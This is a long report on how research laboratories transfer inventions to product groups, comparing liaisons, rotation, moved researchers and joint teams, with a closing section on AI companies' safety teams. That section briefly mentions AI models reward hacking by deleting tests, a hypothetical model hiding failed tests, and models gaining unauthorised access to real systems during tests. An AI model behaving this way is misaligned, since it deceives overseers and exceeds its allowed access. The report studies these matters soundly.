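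A laboratory loses more when a transfer succeeds. At the optical company, the researcher whose product reached the market was the one who left to run a business. A laboratory that moves each inventor out with the invention is left with researchers whose work wasn't adopted and new recruits who haven't invented anything yet. Companies with a steady supply of good graduates can sustain this for a long time, but even the first departure would affect a group of 11 researchers like the one at the minicomputer maker.

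Researchers could also refuse to move, even in Japan, where few people changed employers. One major electronics firm told Kenney and Florida that it had wanted to move a development group of 60 people to a factory in Kyushu, in the country's far south-west. Nearly half declined and took jobs with other companies.

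## Does a moved researcher's knowledge spread in the receiving group?

A moved researcher's knowledge has spread only when her new colleagues can use it without her. That is much harder to date than her move, but accounts of rotation often treat the two as one event. Suppose the inventor of a ceramic coating joins a pump division, which starts shipping coated seals within six months. If she prepares every surface herself, her colleagues have not learned to do it, and coating stops when she falls ill.

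The appointed liaisons Nochur and Allen studied used the research centre's technologies but did not spread them. A researcher who moves to a division with her own invention understands it far better than a liaison would, but she may not know anyone there.

### What moves and what stays behind

Some of what the coating's inventor brings to the pump engineers is unwritten. Constance Helfat, a strategy professor, explains in the Tuck School of Business's *The nuances of knowledge transfer* that much of what engineers know about implementing a technology is in their heads. The inventor may be able to tell from the look of a surface that the coating will peel. She also remembers what failed, and without her the pump engineers might spend months on a primer she gave up on years ago.

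A researcher who moves also brings her contacts. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should auld acquaintance be forgot*, studied people who changed employers and pointed out that each move opens a channel between the old firm and the new one. This makes it hard to tell whether the new employer gains from the newcomer's knowledge or from her contacts. The old employer can also gain. Oettl and Agrawal (2008) found that when inventors moved to another country, more knowledge flowed back from the new country and firm to the firm they had left. They were surprised that this effect was only twice as strong when the inventor stayed within the same multinational.

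Argote and Fahrenkopf (2016), in *Knowledge transfer in organizations*, organise the subject around members, tasks, tools and networks, most of which stay behind when one member leaves. A researcher who invents a coating and then moves to the pump division leaves behind her furnace, the technician who ran it and the laboratory's routine for cleaning samples. If the coating depended on any of these, it may fail in the pump division even though she knows the method perfectly, and the engineers there may blame her or the coating.

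### How newcomers get to know people

Colleagues have to talk to a newcomer before they can learn from her. Lee and Allen (1981), in *Organizational Integration of New Technical Staff as a Function of the Nature of Work*, compared 68 technical staff who had been in a corporate laboratory for less than two years with 175 veterans. The newcomers were recruited from outside the company, and about 70 per cent had previously worked elsewhere. The laboratory's size and the fifteen weeks of communication records match Katz and Tushman's study, so the two studies almost certainly used the same data.

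Lee and Allen chose two years because Gerstberger found in 1971 that new technical employees take about that long to become part of an organisation's network. Until then, they have fewer contacts and talk more among themselves.

The newcomers averaged 24.8 technical conversations a week with colleagues in the laboratory and the veterans 29.4, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The gap was proportionally wider for conversations with other parts of the company, such as marketing and manufacturing, where newcomers averaged 3.3 a week and veterans 5.3. Both groups averaged 2.2 a week with people outside the company.

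Newcomers did not talk significantly less than veterans within their own division of the laboratory. But new researchers had slightly less than half as many contacts with other divisions as veteran researchers did, and new development engineers had less than a third as many. Where the technology or the market was changing fast, new development engineers had a sixth as many.

Development projects seemed to need those contacts, since teams on the better-rated ones talked more with other divisions, production and marketing. The new development engineers also reported about twice as many contacts with outside professionals as the veterans, but the number varied so much among them that the difference was not statistically significant. The engineers with the freshest outside knowledge may therefore have had the fewest ways to spread it beyond their own division.

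Lee and Allen compared different people at one time and did not follow newcomers as they settled in. Recruits who never built contacts may have left before becoming veterans, so the comparison may overstate how much time helps newcomers build contacts. No one traced whether a newcomer's ideas ended up in a design.

A researcher who moves within her own company already knows the central laboratory and some of the company's standards. But the coating's inventor would be as new to the factory and the sales staff as any recruit. If Gerstberger's two years apply to her, a one-year loan to the pump division would end while she was still getting to know people.

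### Experiments with moved members

In a company, a group may reject a newcomer's method because it is worse than the group's own, or because of who brought it. To separate these reasons, Kane, Argote and Levine (2005), in *Knowledge transfer between groups via personnel rotation*, ran an experiment in which they moved members between small production groups. They varied both the quality of the newcomer's method and whether the newcomer and the group shared an identity.

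Kane (2010) used a similar design, in which one member transferred to another group and brought a production routine. Some groups shared a superordinate identity, meaning that their members thought of both groups as parts of one larger group. As Kane had predicted, these groups used the newcomer's knowledge more often than groups without one. In the pump division, the equivalent would be whether the engineers see the coating's inventor as a fellow employee of the pump company or as someone from the laboratory.

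The size of the effect depended on how demonstrable the knowledge was, meaning how easily the group could recognise its merit. The pump engineers can check within an afternoon whether a coating survives the wash line. They can't quickly check the inventor's warning that it will crack after three years at sea, so their opinion of her probably matters more in that case.

This gives some experimental support to the idea behind "not invented here". But a group in an experiment can change its routine with little effort, while a factory may have to retrain its operators and repeat months of testing, even if its staff share an identity with the inventor.

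Gruenfeld, Martorana and Fan (2000), in *What do groups learn from their worldliest members*, studied work groups whose members visited another group doing the same activities and then returned. After the visits, everyone produced more unique ideas than before, including the members who had stayed behind. But when the groups wrote an essay about group work, they were significantly less likely to use the ideas of the members who had been away. Colleagues considered the returning members highly involved but also more argumentative, and thought their contributions to the essay less valuable.

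The travellers had less direct influence than before they left, so the result can't be explained by groups sending away people they had never listened to. The travellers may still have influenced their groups indirectly by prompting colleagues to think of new ideas, though everyone had also had more practice at the task by then, which could explain those ideas too.

This experiment most closely resembles the end of a loan, when the coating's inventor returns to the central laboratory knowing what pumps need. It suggests that she might return with more ideas but have fewer of them accepted. However, the experiment used an essay, which can't be tested to settle an argument as a coating can on the wash line.

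### Engineers who moved between drilling units

The best field evidence on moves inside one company comes from *Transferring Knowledge by Transferring Individuals* (2022), in which Stadler, Helfat and Verona studied drilling engineers who moved between units of a large multinational oil company over nine years. For each job assignment, they compared the unit's drilling cost per metre with the number of innovative technologies the engineer had used before.

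Units that received engineers with more of this experience had lower costs. In a version of the analysis covering 3,197 assignments, each additional technology an engineer had experience with was associated with costs about 4 per cent lower in units that used no innovative technologies. The benefit was smaller in units that used more of them.

The shrinking benefit puzzled the researchers until they separated units using familiar technologies from units introducing new ones, according to Tuck School of Business. With familiar technologies, the engineer's knowledge largely duplicated what the unit already had. When the technology was new to the unit, the engineer and the technology together cut costs by more than the sum of their separate effects.

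These results show that moving people can improve a unit's performance, but an experienced engineer could lower the cost of a well by making better decisions himself, even if his colleagues learned nothing. Finding out whether his knowledge had spread would have required checking how the unit drilled after he left. The engineers also moved between units that did the same job. A researcher who joins a product group changes her kind of work as well as her colleagues, so communication impedance is likely to be a bigger problem for her.

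### What patent citations can show

Most research on mobile inventors relies on patents, which name their inventors and cite earlier patents. If a pump division starts citing a central laboratory's patents after one of the laboratory's inventors joins the division, she probably brought some knowledge with her.

Patent citations can show that a moved researcher's knowledge is in use without showing that it has reached her new colleagues. Suppose the receiving division files ten patents that cite the laboratory's work on coatings, and eight of them name her as an inventor. Those eight show that she has carried on with her own research. Only the other two could be evidence of spread, and even those are uncertain, because patent lawyers and examiners add citations to work that the inventors may never have read. Citations also miss knowledge that the division doesn't patent, such as a surface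 preparation it keeps secret or a primer that didn't work.

A better approach is to study the people who were already in the receiving group. Slavova, Fosfuri and De Castro (2016), in *Learning by Hiring*, did this for scientists hired from outside. They noted growing evidence that new scientists affect the rest of the organisation, but little systematic research on how.

It is also hard to separate the effect of a move from its causes in patent studies. Castellani, Perri and Scalera (2022) found that inventors' moves within a multinational were associated with more integration of knowledge, and moves between firms with less. This would fit Kane's results, since colleagues in one company already share an identity. But they also share databases and often lawyers, which could lead to citations even if no one moved.

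Overlapping working hours are another possible cause. In a preliminary paper, Bircan, Javorcik and Pauly (2021) reported that multinationals whose headquarters and subsidiaries shared more business hours had more inventors moving between countries and more citations within the firm. People who can telephone each other during the working day may share more knowledge and find it easier to arrange a transfer, so the citations might have increased even if the inventors had not moved.

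### Do movers succeed only because they are strong?

Managers don't choose at random which researchers to move. A company that wants a transfer to succeed may send its best researcher with its most promising technology, and both might have done well without the move.

Inventors' productivity and their moves between firms seem to influence each other. Toth and Lengyel (2015), in *Co-inventor networks and innovation quality*, cite evidence that well-connected inventors are more productive, which gives other firms a reason to hire them, and that moving also makes inventors more productive. Their own method compares how movers' patents changed with how other inventors' patents changed over the same period. This removes the effect of any lasting difference in talent, but it can still mislead if firms tend to hire inventors who are already improving.

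The drilling study offers a more direct test. Engineers applied for posts through an internal job market, and the company chose them mainly for their drilling skills, so their experience with innovative technologies was often incidental. Stadler and colleagues also controlled for each engineer's seniority, time in the firm and other characteristics. To check whether the hiring process could explain the lower costs, they modelled which engineers the units hired, comparing them with engineers who could have moved but didn't.

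The researchers did not detect selection bias, and the main results hardly changed. But by the figures in their table, chance would produce a sign of selection at least this strong about 17 per cent of the time, so some selection may have gone undetected. (Their text gives the probability as 0.1187, but the table lists that number as the standard error.) The test also assumes that the expertise a unit had last year affects this year's costs only through hiring. The researchers argued that a unit's engineers change from year to year, but some were on continuing assignments and could have affected costs directly.

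Two other results count against talent as the full explanation. Units with less expertise in innovative technologies were more likely to hire, which would be surprising if movers mostly joined units that were already ahead. The extra benefit also appeared only where a technology was new to the unit, although a generally excellent engineer should have been useful everywhere. Talent could still explain this second result if it matters more with new technologies because they are harder to use.

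Experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter can decide who moves. In the dissertation *Knowledge Transfer by Employees Across Firm Boundaries*, Fahrenkopf combined industry records and interviews with a laboratory experiment in which participants moved between groups at random. Kane's result is also hard to attribute to talent, because the groups differed in whether they shared an identity with the newcomer.

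None of this accounts for how laboratories choose which inventions to transfer with a researcher. Managers usually send a researcher along with her invention when they think the invention is worth the trouble. Such inventions would then succeed more often than others even if the researcher's presence made no difference.

### When groups adopted a mover's method

The groups Kane studied were more likely to adopt a newcomer's routine when they saw her as one of their own. The drilling units gained most when the incoming engineer had knowledge they lacked. These conditions can conflict because people with knowledge a group lacks have often spent their careers elsewhere.

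Stadler's *Is redeploying staff the secret ingredient when introducing innovative technology?* advises managers to look for receptive colleagues who have used an earlier generation of the technology, or who have a problem they haven't been able to solve without it. It also suggests letting large projects subsidise trials in smaller ones, so that a team need not risk its own results. This is practical advice rather than a tested finding, but it addresses the burden of changing a routine, which Kane's experiment left out.

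The coating's inventor would do best to start with the two engineers in the pump division whose seals keep failing. They have a reason to listen and can see on the wash line whether she is right. If a larger product line pays for the trial, they can ruin a few seals while learning to prepare the surface themselves.

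## Which arrangements raised the rate of transfer?

No one seems to have shown that a liaison, a moved researcher or a joint team raised the transfer rate in any company. Most researchers who studied these arrangements measured something else, such as managers' ratings, conversations or drilling costs. A few followed projects until a product group took them or the company dropped them, but didn't compare similar projects handled in different ways.

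### Eighteen projects at IBM

In a 1979 study of 18 IBM projects, Cohen, Keller and Streeter examined what affected the transfer of technology from research into profitable business. The textbook *Managing Research, Development, and Innovation* discusses the factors they identified in order of importance. The first is technical understanding, meaning researchers must fully understand the main technology.

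If that ranking is right, some transfers are at risk before anyone tries to move the result out of the laboratory. Suppose the inventor of the ceramic coating knows that it sticks to steel but not why it does. If the pump division changes the detergent in its wash line, she can predict no better than the pump engineers whether the coating will survive, so even a year of working beside them might not help much.

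A ranking doesn't show how much each factor mattered, though, and 18 projects are too few to estimate it well. For example, suppose nine of the 18 had succeeded, and joint teams had worked on seven of the successes and four of the failures. Even if joint teams made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three.

These invented figures wouldn't give a transfer rate either, because that also depends on what share of all the company's projects succeeded. If half succeeded, the success rate would be 64 per cent with a joint team and 29 per cent without one. If a fifth succeeded, the rates would be 30 and 9 per cent.

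IBM may also have been a poor place to look for the effect of moving people. Pugh's *Technology Transfer* describes how the company spread the manufacture of its own semiconductor circuits to plants in Vermont and France in the 1960s, always sending knowledgeable staff with the technology. If a company moves staff in every transfer, successful or not, a ranking like Cohen's would not show the effect of moving them, however much it mattered.

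### A base rate from Sumitomo Electric

Osawa and Miyazaki (2005), in *An Analysis of R&D Project Performance from Research to Commercialization*, came closer to a complete count of projects. They used the records of research projects at Sumitomo Electric, a diversified Japanese manufacturer, from 1997 to 2002, excluding those still at the exploratory stage. They then surveyed the project leaders about how far each had progressed.

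In this study, a technology counted as transferred when it was ready to commercialise and had passed to an existing business unit or to the company's new development unit. It counted as commercialised if it had real sales, however small, and as a commercial success if sales and profit exceeded set targets within five years of the product's release.

Of the projects that had ended by 2004, 56 per cent achieved transfer, 41 per cent reached commercialisation and 24 per cent became commercial successes. The table shows where the others failed and why. (A few projects were too recent to judge at the last two stages.)

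| Stage | Share that failed | Technical problems | Market factors | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 44% of all projects | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Commercialisation | 24% of those transferred | 71% | 29% | – |
| Commercial success | 39% of those commercialised | 33% | 67% | – |

The 56 per cent differs slightly from a transfer rate as this report defines it, because its denominator includes projects that ended before anyone could have offered them to a business unit. About 16 per cent of the projects never left the research stage. If none of those achieved transfer, the rate among projects that reached development was about 67 per cent. However, a project that no existing business wanted could still count as a transfer if the new development unit took it.

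Osawa and Miyazaki gave percentages but not the number of projects, so the margin of error is unclear. With 50 projects, the 95 per cent interval around 56 per cent would run from about 42 to 70 per cent. With 200, it would run from 49 to 63.

The rate also depended on what the researchers were working on. Projects for the car industry and projects to build whole systems reached a business unit less often than those in electronics and industrial materials, where Sumitomo already did most of its business. Anyone comparing two laboratories with different liaison arrangements would have to allow for differences in their projects, which could easily have a larger effect than the liaison.

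Most of the reasons for failed transfers seemed to have little to do with communication. In two-thirds of the technical failures, the researchers couldn't get the performance they needed. In the other third, the product would have cost too much. The most common market problem was a small market that clearly wasn't going to grow much.

A better link to the business units might still have helped some of these projects. A pump engineer could have told the coating's inventor in the first month what price customers would accept. If such advice had rescued half of the projects that failed for cost or market reasons, the share of projects achieving transfer would have risen by about 13 points, to 69 per cent.

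But the engineer might equally have told the researcher that the project was hopeless. She would then have stopped sooner and started on something else, which would have saved the company money without increasing the number of transfers.

Some refusals may also be recorded under the wrong category, because none of the categories corresponds to "not invented here" and a manager who doesn't want the laboratory's product can say that the market is too small. Osawa worked at Sumitomo, which presumably helped him get the records, but project leaders at any company may find it easier to blame the market than their colleagues.

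Of the technical failures at the commercialisation stage, 27 per cent were technologies that had only improved existing ones and reduced their costs. These counted as failures because they led to no new product, even though the business units had used them. This is another reason to judge a liaison arrangement by transfers instead of product launches, at least in a company where much of the research goes into making existing products more cheaply.

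Other companies can use Sumitomo's figures for comparison. But the figures don't show which arrangement works best, because Osawa and Miyazaki sorted the projects by market, product type and duration, not by how the researchers had worked with the business units.

### Satisfied users and confident managers

Leonard-Barton and Sinha (1993), in *Developer-User Interaction and User Satisfaction in Internal Technology-Transfer*, examined how developers and users worked together. They analysed 34 projects in four large electronics companies, in which developers built technical systems for operating units of the same firm. They expected a transfer to depend partly on the system's cost, its quality and how well it fitted with what the unit already had. They also predicted that users would need to take part in the development, and that both sides would need to be willing to adapt, with developers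 changing the system and users changing how they worked. The data supported both predictions.

This is some of the better evidence for joint work inside a company, and the idea of mutual adaptation is also useful. If a coating peels off in the wash line, the inventor can reformulate it or the factory can change the wash. A joint team that includes someone from the factory can consider both options, while a researcher working alone will probably think only of the first.

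However, Leonard-Barton and Sinha measured user satisfaction with systems that developers had already sent to the operating units. Satisfied users show that a system was well received, but not that the unit would otherwise have rejected it. People who helped to design a system may also be reluctant to criticise it. And an internal software tool, unlike a coated seal, doesn't have to find customers.

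Later research on information systems gives the finding modest support. *A New Look at the Relationship between User Involvement* (2009) reviews 28 empirical studies and concludes that users' involvement matters to a system's success, though it notes that earlier attempts to link the two had mixed results.

Competing American companies funded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and had to turn its results into products themselves. *Technology transfer in multi-organizational environments* (Smilor and Gibson, 1991) draws on interviews, archives and a survey at MCC. It suggests that transfer depends on communication, the distance between the two sides, how ambiguous the technology is ("equivocality"), and motivation.

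MCC's member companies owned its research, but MCC was an outside organisation with its own staff and priorities, so transferring research to a member company was probably harder than transferring it between two departments of one firm.

In *Knowledge and Technology Transfer*, Sung and Gibson surveyed MCC's researchers and managers and the member companies' representatives. Of the 430 people they approached, 146 replied. Person-to-person contact had the highest average score of the 16 items, at 5.66. Setting up a transfer office or committee scored 3.92, a product champion scored 3.13, and establishing collaborative research programmes scored lowest, at 2.38.

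The last two scores are surprising, because champions and joint programmes are among the most popular remedies for failed transfers. But some questions asked what helped or hindered transfer, others how effective a method was, and others what would improve it. A low score for joint programmes could therefore mean that they don't work, or that respondents already paying for one saw little need for another.

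Sung and Gibson then sorted the 146 respondents into four groups by their answers on the four factors. One group of 38 answered favourably on all four factors, and another of 31 answered unfavourably on all four. They used the groups to draw a grid of situations in which transfer is more or less likely to succeed. The grid is a reasonable hypothesis, but Sung and Gibson grouped people by their opinions, not technologies by whether member companies adopted them.

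By 1991 MCC had spent about $350 million of its members' money, obtained 56 patents and issued more than 50 licences for its technologies. The licences suggest that someone wanted the results, but do not show that the licensees used them.

Managers with experience of transfer tend to favour moving people. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992), participants stressed that no single method was enough, but they listed moving specialists into other divisions among the most effective, along with consultation and joint projects. They considered research reports and seminars less effective. This matches what Japanese managers told Kenney and Florida. Both groups had done the job and may well be right, but neither had counted transfers.

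### A failed transfer with a good process

A good process did not guarantee successful transfer at the Swiss-Swedish engineering company ABB. *Technology Transfer*, by Larsson, Wall and colleagues, describes five successful transfers and one failure there. Two of the four researchers worked at ABB's corporate research unit and two at a Swedish university.

One of the successes was a prototype for robot automation. People in the business unit had argued about the idea for years and were glad to have someone neutral try it. The researchers met the business unit every week for a year and moved their laboratory there during the busiest periods. They also insisted from the start that the business unit name someone to receive the technology. The business unit eventually hired a person who had worked on the project as a temporary employee of the research unit.

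In another case, the research unit spent its first year mostly on work that a product company had ordered, which involved little research. This gave the researchers credibility, and the product company was willing to listen when they later proposed their own tools.

The failure was a tool for predicting the timing of an industrial control system. A university developed it over three years with ABB's research unit as the go-between, and the plan was to pass it first to the research unit and then to the product company. In the final year, all three met often and frequently discussed the handover. The university and the research unit even used job rotation.

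The product company still wouldn't take over the tool. It had people who could have maintained the software, but it didn't think the benefit justified assigning developers to the work, and it couldn't hire more at the time. The university and the research unit packaged the tool so that the company's staff could use it without maintaining the code.

Larsson and colleagues add that everyone involved was extremely satisfied with how the work had gone, so a satisfaction survey would have rated the project a success. It was also a success if any use counts as transfer, but a failure under a strict definition that requires the receiving group to take responsibility for the technology. The choice of definition would therefore change the result for one project in six.

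The account of this case suggests that people rotated between the university and the research unit but the obstacle was at the product company, so the case doesn't show that rotation fails. A researcher who moved to the company might have maintained the tool herself. In three of the five successes, someone who knew both sides played a large part: the temporary employee, a researcher who became a consultant at the receiving company, and another researcher who had once worked on development there. Larsson and colleagues list moving people along with the technology among the things that helped. It is hard to conclude more, because there is only one failure for comparison and the people involved chose which cases to describe.

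### The evidence side by side

The table lists the most informative study of each arrangement. No study of adoption inside a company covers gatekeepers, rotation or researcher transfer, so the table includes some studies discussed in earlier sections.

| Arrangement | Best study | Outcome measured | Size of effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological gatekeeper | Katz and Tushman, 60 projects | Managers' ratings of projects | Correlation of 0.51 in development and −0.47 in research | Concerned knowledge from outside the company |
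| Appointed liaison | Nochur and Allen, one company | Use and spread of a research centre's technologies | Appointees used more but did not spread it; direction only | Company may have appointed enthusiasts |
| Researcher transfer, in the field | Stadler and colleagues, 3,197 job assignments | Drilling cost per metre | Cost about 4% lower per technology the engineer had used, in units using none | Engineers moved between units that did the same work |
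| Researcher transfer, in experiments | Kane, small groups | Whether a group used a newcomer's routine | Used more often when the groups shared an identity; direction only | Tested shared identity, not whether moving someone helps |
| Rotation | Kusunoki and Numagami, one manufacturer | How often and when engineers moved | None measured | No company with less rotation to compare |
| Joint work with users | Leonard-Barton and Sinha, 34 projects | Users' satisfaction | Positive; direction only | Users may be satisfied with something they helped design |
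| Transfer office | Sung and Gibson, 146 replies | Opinions | Scored 3.92, against 5.66 for personal contact | Counted no transfers |
| Several at once | Cohen and colleagues, 18 projects | Success or failure | A ranking of factors | Few projects, with outcomes already known |

The sizes of these effects can't be compared because the studies used different measures, such as correlations with managers' ratings and drilling costs. The evidence on joint work is probably the most relevant, since Leonard-Barton and Sinha studied several companies' own developers and users. The drilling study has the most careful analysis of cause and effect, but it is less relevant to the question.

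### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Researchers who choose projects after the outcome is known have to rely on the memories of people who also know it. These people will remember an engineer who argued for a coating that is now on every pump the company sells, but they may forget an equally determined engineer whose coating was dropped, or remember that engineer as a nuisance. Advocates will then seem to matter even if failed projects had them as often as successful ones.

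Companies also rarely try one arrangement at a time. Edward Roberts and Alan Frohman described three kinds of bridge for getting research into use: human, procedural and organisational. The pump company could move the inventor (a human bridge), draw up a joint plan for the coating (a procedural one) and create a special unit to launch new seals (an organisational one). A company that cares about the coating may well do all three.

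IBM did something similar in 1961, when it set up a task force of eleven people from research, development and marketing for System/360, the family of compatible computers it announced in 1964. John Fairclough, an engineer from its English laboratory, used the task force to promote the control store, a fast memory that directs the flow of information inside a computer. IBM had rejected an earlier design of his that used one, but other IBM laboratories now adopted the idea.

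The task force may deserve the credit, but its effect can't be separated from those of other changes at IBM. By then the company had also put its competing development groups under one executive, and it badly needed computers that could all run the same programs. Fairclough's control store was a cheap way to achieve that. In Pugh's account all of this happened together, and there is no comparable case with the task force but without the single executive.

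The hardest problem is that managers put more effort into work they expect to succeed, as in the studies of gatekeepers and moved researchers. Suppose the pump company finishes 40 projects, 20 promising and 20 doubtful. The pump division adopts 75 per cent of the promising projects and 25 per cent of the doubtful ones, whether or not they have a joint team. If managers set up joint teams for 16 of the promising projects and four of the doubtful ones, the division will adopt 13 of the 20 projects with joint teams and only seven of the 20 without, even though the teams had no effect.

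The division will adopt 13 of the 20 projects with a joint team (65 per cent) and seven of the 20 without one (35 per cent). The teams will seem to have raised the transfer rate by 30 percentage points even though they had no effect. The bias could also run the other way. If managers send researchers only to handovers that are already going badly, moving people will look useless even when it helps.

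### A fairer comparison

A company could test whether joint teams raise the rate of transfer by assigning them to projects at random. Before work starts, managers would score each project's prospects and group projects with similar scores. A draw within each group would decide which projects get a joint team and which get the usual report and presentation at the end. The company would write down in advance what counts as adoption, such as a pump division using the lab's coating in a seal it sells. Two years later, someone who doesn't know how each project was run would check whether its results had been adopted.

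The draw has to happen early because a joint team changes the research as well as the handover. For the same reason, the company should count every project that started, including those it abandoned. Otherwise a joint team could raise its transfer rate just by dropping doubtful projects early.

To test the effect of moving a researcher, the company could hold the random draw later, when the result is ready. It could also test the parts of the bundle separately, for example by giving half of the projects in each group extra money for the receiving engineers' time. Judging by the tool that ABB's product company turned down, this money could matter as much as who moves.

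The company would also have to watch the product group's other work. If the pump division has enough engineers to introduce only three new technologies a year, it may adopt the coating because the inventor is there to push for it, and leave out a better bearing from another team. Projects with a moved researcher would then do better than the others, but the division would adopt the same number as before. The company could check for this by comparing divisions that received researchers with divisions that didn't, though very few companies have enough divisions.

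Even the simpler test needs many projects. If the usual rate is 56 per cent, as at Sumitomo, a company would need about 175 projects to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 76 per cent, and almost 750 to detect a rise to 66 per cent. A laboratory that finished 20 suitable projects a year would need nearly nine years to reach 175, and it would probably have reorganised by then.

Several companies could pool their projects if they agreed on what counts as adoption. A company that already lends researchers to its divisions could also start with few changes. It probably has more requests than people to send, so when two requests seem equally good, managers could toss a coin and record what happens to both.

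## How do AI companies connect safety researchers with model and product teams?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, employ researchers who study how to make AI systems safe. These researchers develop training methods, tests for dangerous abilities, and monitors for bad behaviour. Their work protects people only once a model team uses it in training or a product team builds it into a product, so those teams are the receiving groups. Companies can also embed safety researchers in those teams by seating them together, by having the researchers report to the team's managers, or both.

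Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried several arrangements that resemble those of older industrial laboratories. The table pairs each with the closest older arrangement.

| Date | Company | Change | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved its Superalignment team | Changed reporting line |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Sent the seven staff of its Mission Alignment team to other teams | Moved staff, probably without a safety method to carry |
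| April 2026 | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers, and some model researchers, to security and related work | Temporary move, towards safety work |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Put its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety | Changed reporting line |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Used one safety researcher as its main technical contact with outside investigators | Appointed liaison |
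| August 2026 | Anthropic | Had alignment and reinforcement learning teams improve training tasks together | Joint team |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Gave six outside evaluators desks and employee-level access | Embedding by seat, with outsiders |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Signed agreements with four outside evaluators | Embedding by seat, with outsiders and narrower access |

Informal relay may be common even though it is missing from the table. Companies don't announce it when a safety researcher tells a friend on a model team about a new test over lunch.

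Google DeepMind is missing too. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Google signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. That isn't enough to classify how Google DeepMind connects its own safety researchers with the people who build Gemini, since a company could sign such an agreement regardless of where its safety researchers work.

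### OpenAI's reporting lines

OpenAI announced Superalignment in 2023 and promised the team 20 per cent of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Another team, AGI Readiness, came to an end in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

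In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the story, OpenAI had created the team to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Next Web calls the team Superalignment's successor, but that would make it a technical safety team.

Platformer's account is probably the better guide, since The Next Web mentions the team only in passing. The team's name is confusing because "alignment" normally means making a model behave as its developers intend. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist", which also sounds more like explaining a mission than training models. The end of the team is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI handles technical safety research.

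In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. The change affected technical staff. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and OpenAI made Saachi Jain interim head of that group. Heidecke had worked on model alignment, rule-based rewards for training, and tests for dangerous abilities.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it was important to integrate safety with the development of the most advanced models and to give it "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". The Next Web attributes these words to a note to staff, while Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* attributes them to a statement to Wired.

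A safety researcher might find, three months before a model's planned release, that it hides failed tests from its users. If safety and research have separate heads, her director has to persuade another director to change the training. Under the July structure, one executive oversees both groups and can tell the model team to fix the problem, but may also have to answer for a late model. Critics quoted by The Next Web made the related point that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

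Chen explained what OpenAI wanted from the change. Finding out whether it worked would require comparing when safety staff joined decisions about models before and after July.

### The disputed end of Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report on 17 August and added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson the next day. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story, so whether OpenAI disbanded the team remains disputed.

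OpenAI and the Financial Times both described senior staff who each take responsibility for one subject, such as biological risk or cyber attacks. OpenAI added that these leads, including one for AI that improves itself, all report to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety. The Financial Times reported that they work within existing teams.

Constantin concluded that no single team now had the whole picture. This could matter when risks combine. For example, a biology lead might find that a model can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, while a cyber lead finds that it can break into a laboratory supplier's ordering system. Someone has to notice that the two abilities are more dangerous together. Based on OpenAI's account, that could be Jain or the Preparedness team, which OpenAI says still exists.

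Dividing the work by subject may also bring specialists closer to the people who need them. A cyber specialist who works every day with the engineers building a coding agent will probably hear about a new feature before a central team does. Neither account makes clear how close the leads are to the model and product teams, so it is uncertain whether the division brought them closer.

### Anthropic's temporary moves

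Anthropic's biggest change moved people from products and models towards safety work, rather than sending researchers to product groups. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy.

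Some researchers also temporarily moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. During pretraining, a model learns from huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

Anthropic disclosed the moves on 31 August, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Fortune (2026) also dates the engineers' reassignment to April, so the moves weren't a response to those incidents.

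Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. A researcher lent for a fixed period may have to leave before the job is done. If the inventor of the ceramic coating returned to the central laboratory after exactly a year, the pump division might still have peeling seals. Under Anthropic's rule, she would stay until the seals passed, but her laboratory wouldn't know when to expect her back.

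Anthropic's product teams also stopped developing most new features during this period, which freed up developers' time. ABB's product company, by contrast, had turned down a useful tool because it couldn't spare the developers. Most companies would find it painful to pause feature work as Anthropic did.

These 150 people should not be counted as additions to safety research, because much of the security work was ordinary computer security, such as reducing the number of accounts that could reach customer data or the files containing a model. Anthropic reported which defences improved, but not whether the engineers worked differently once they returned to their products, which would be evidence that they had brought knowledge back with them.

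### Joint work on training tasks

Anthropic's alignment and reinforcement learning teams are closer to a joint team, and work together on environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. In one environment, a model might have to repair a program and receive a reward when all the program's tests pass. If the model can get the reward by deleting the tests, it learns to cheat, which engineers call reward hacking.

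By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than its monitoring systems could check them. When a monitor flagged one, a person had to decide whether the problem was real, and flawed environments began to pile up. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month. The quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the software and the review process, while the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. A repaired environment needed a new certificate before anyone could use it for training.

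During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix. This kind of arrangement doesn't depend on engineers agreeing with the safety staff, because they can't use a flagged environment until it passes.

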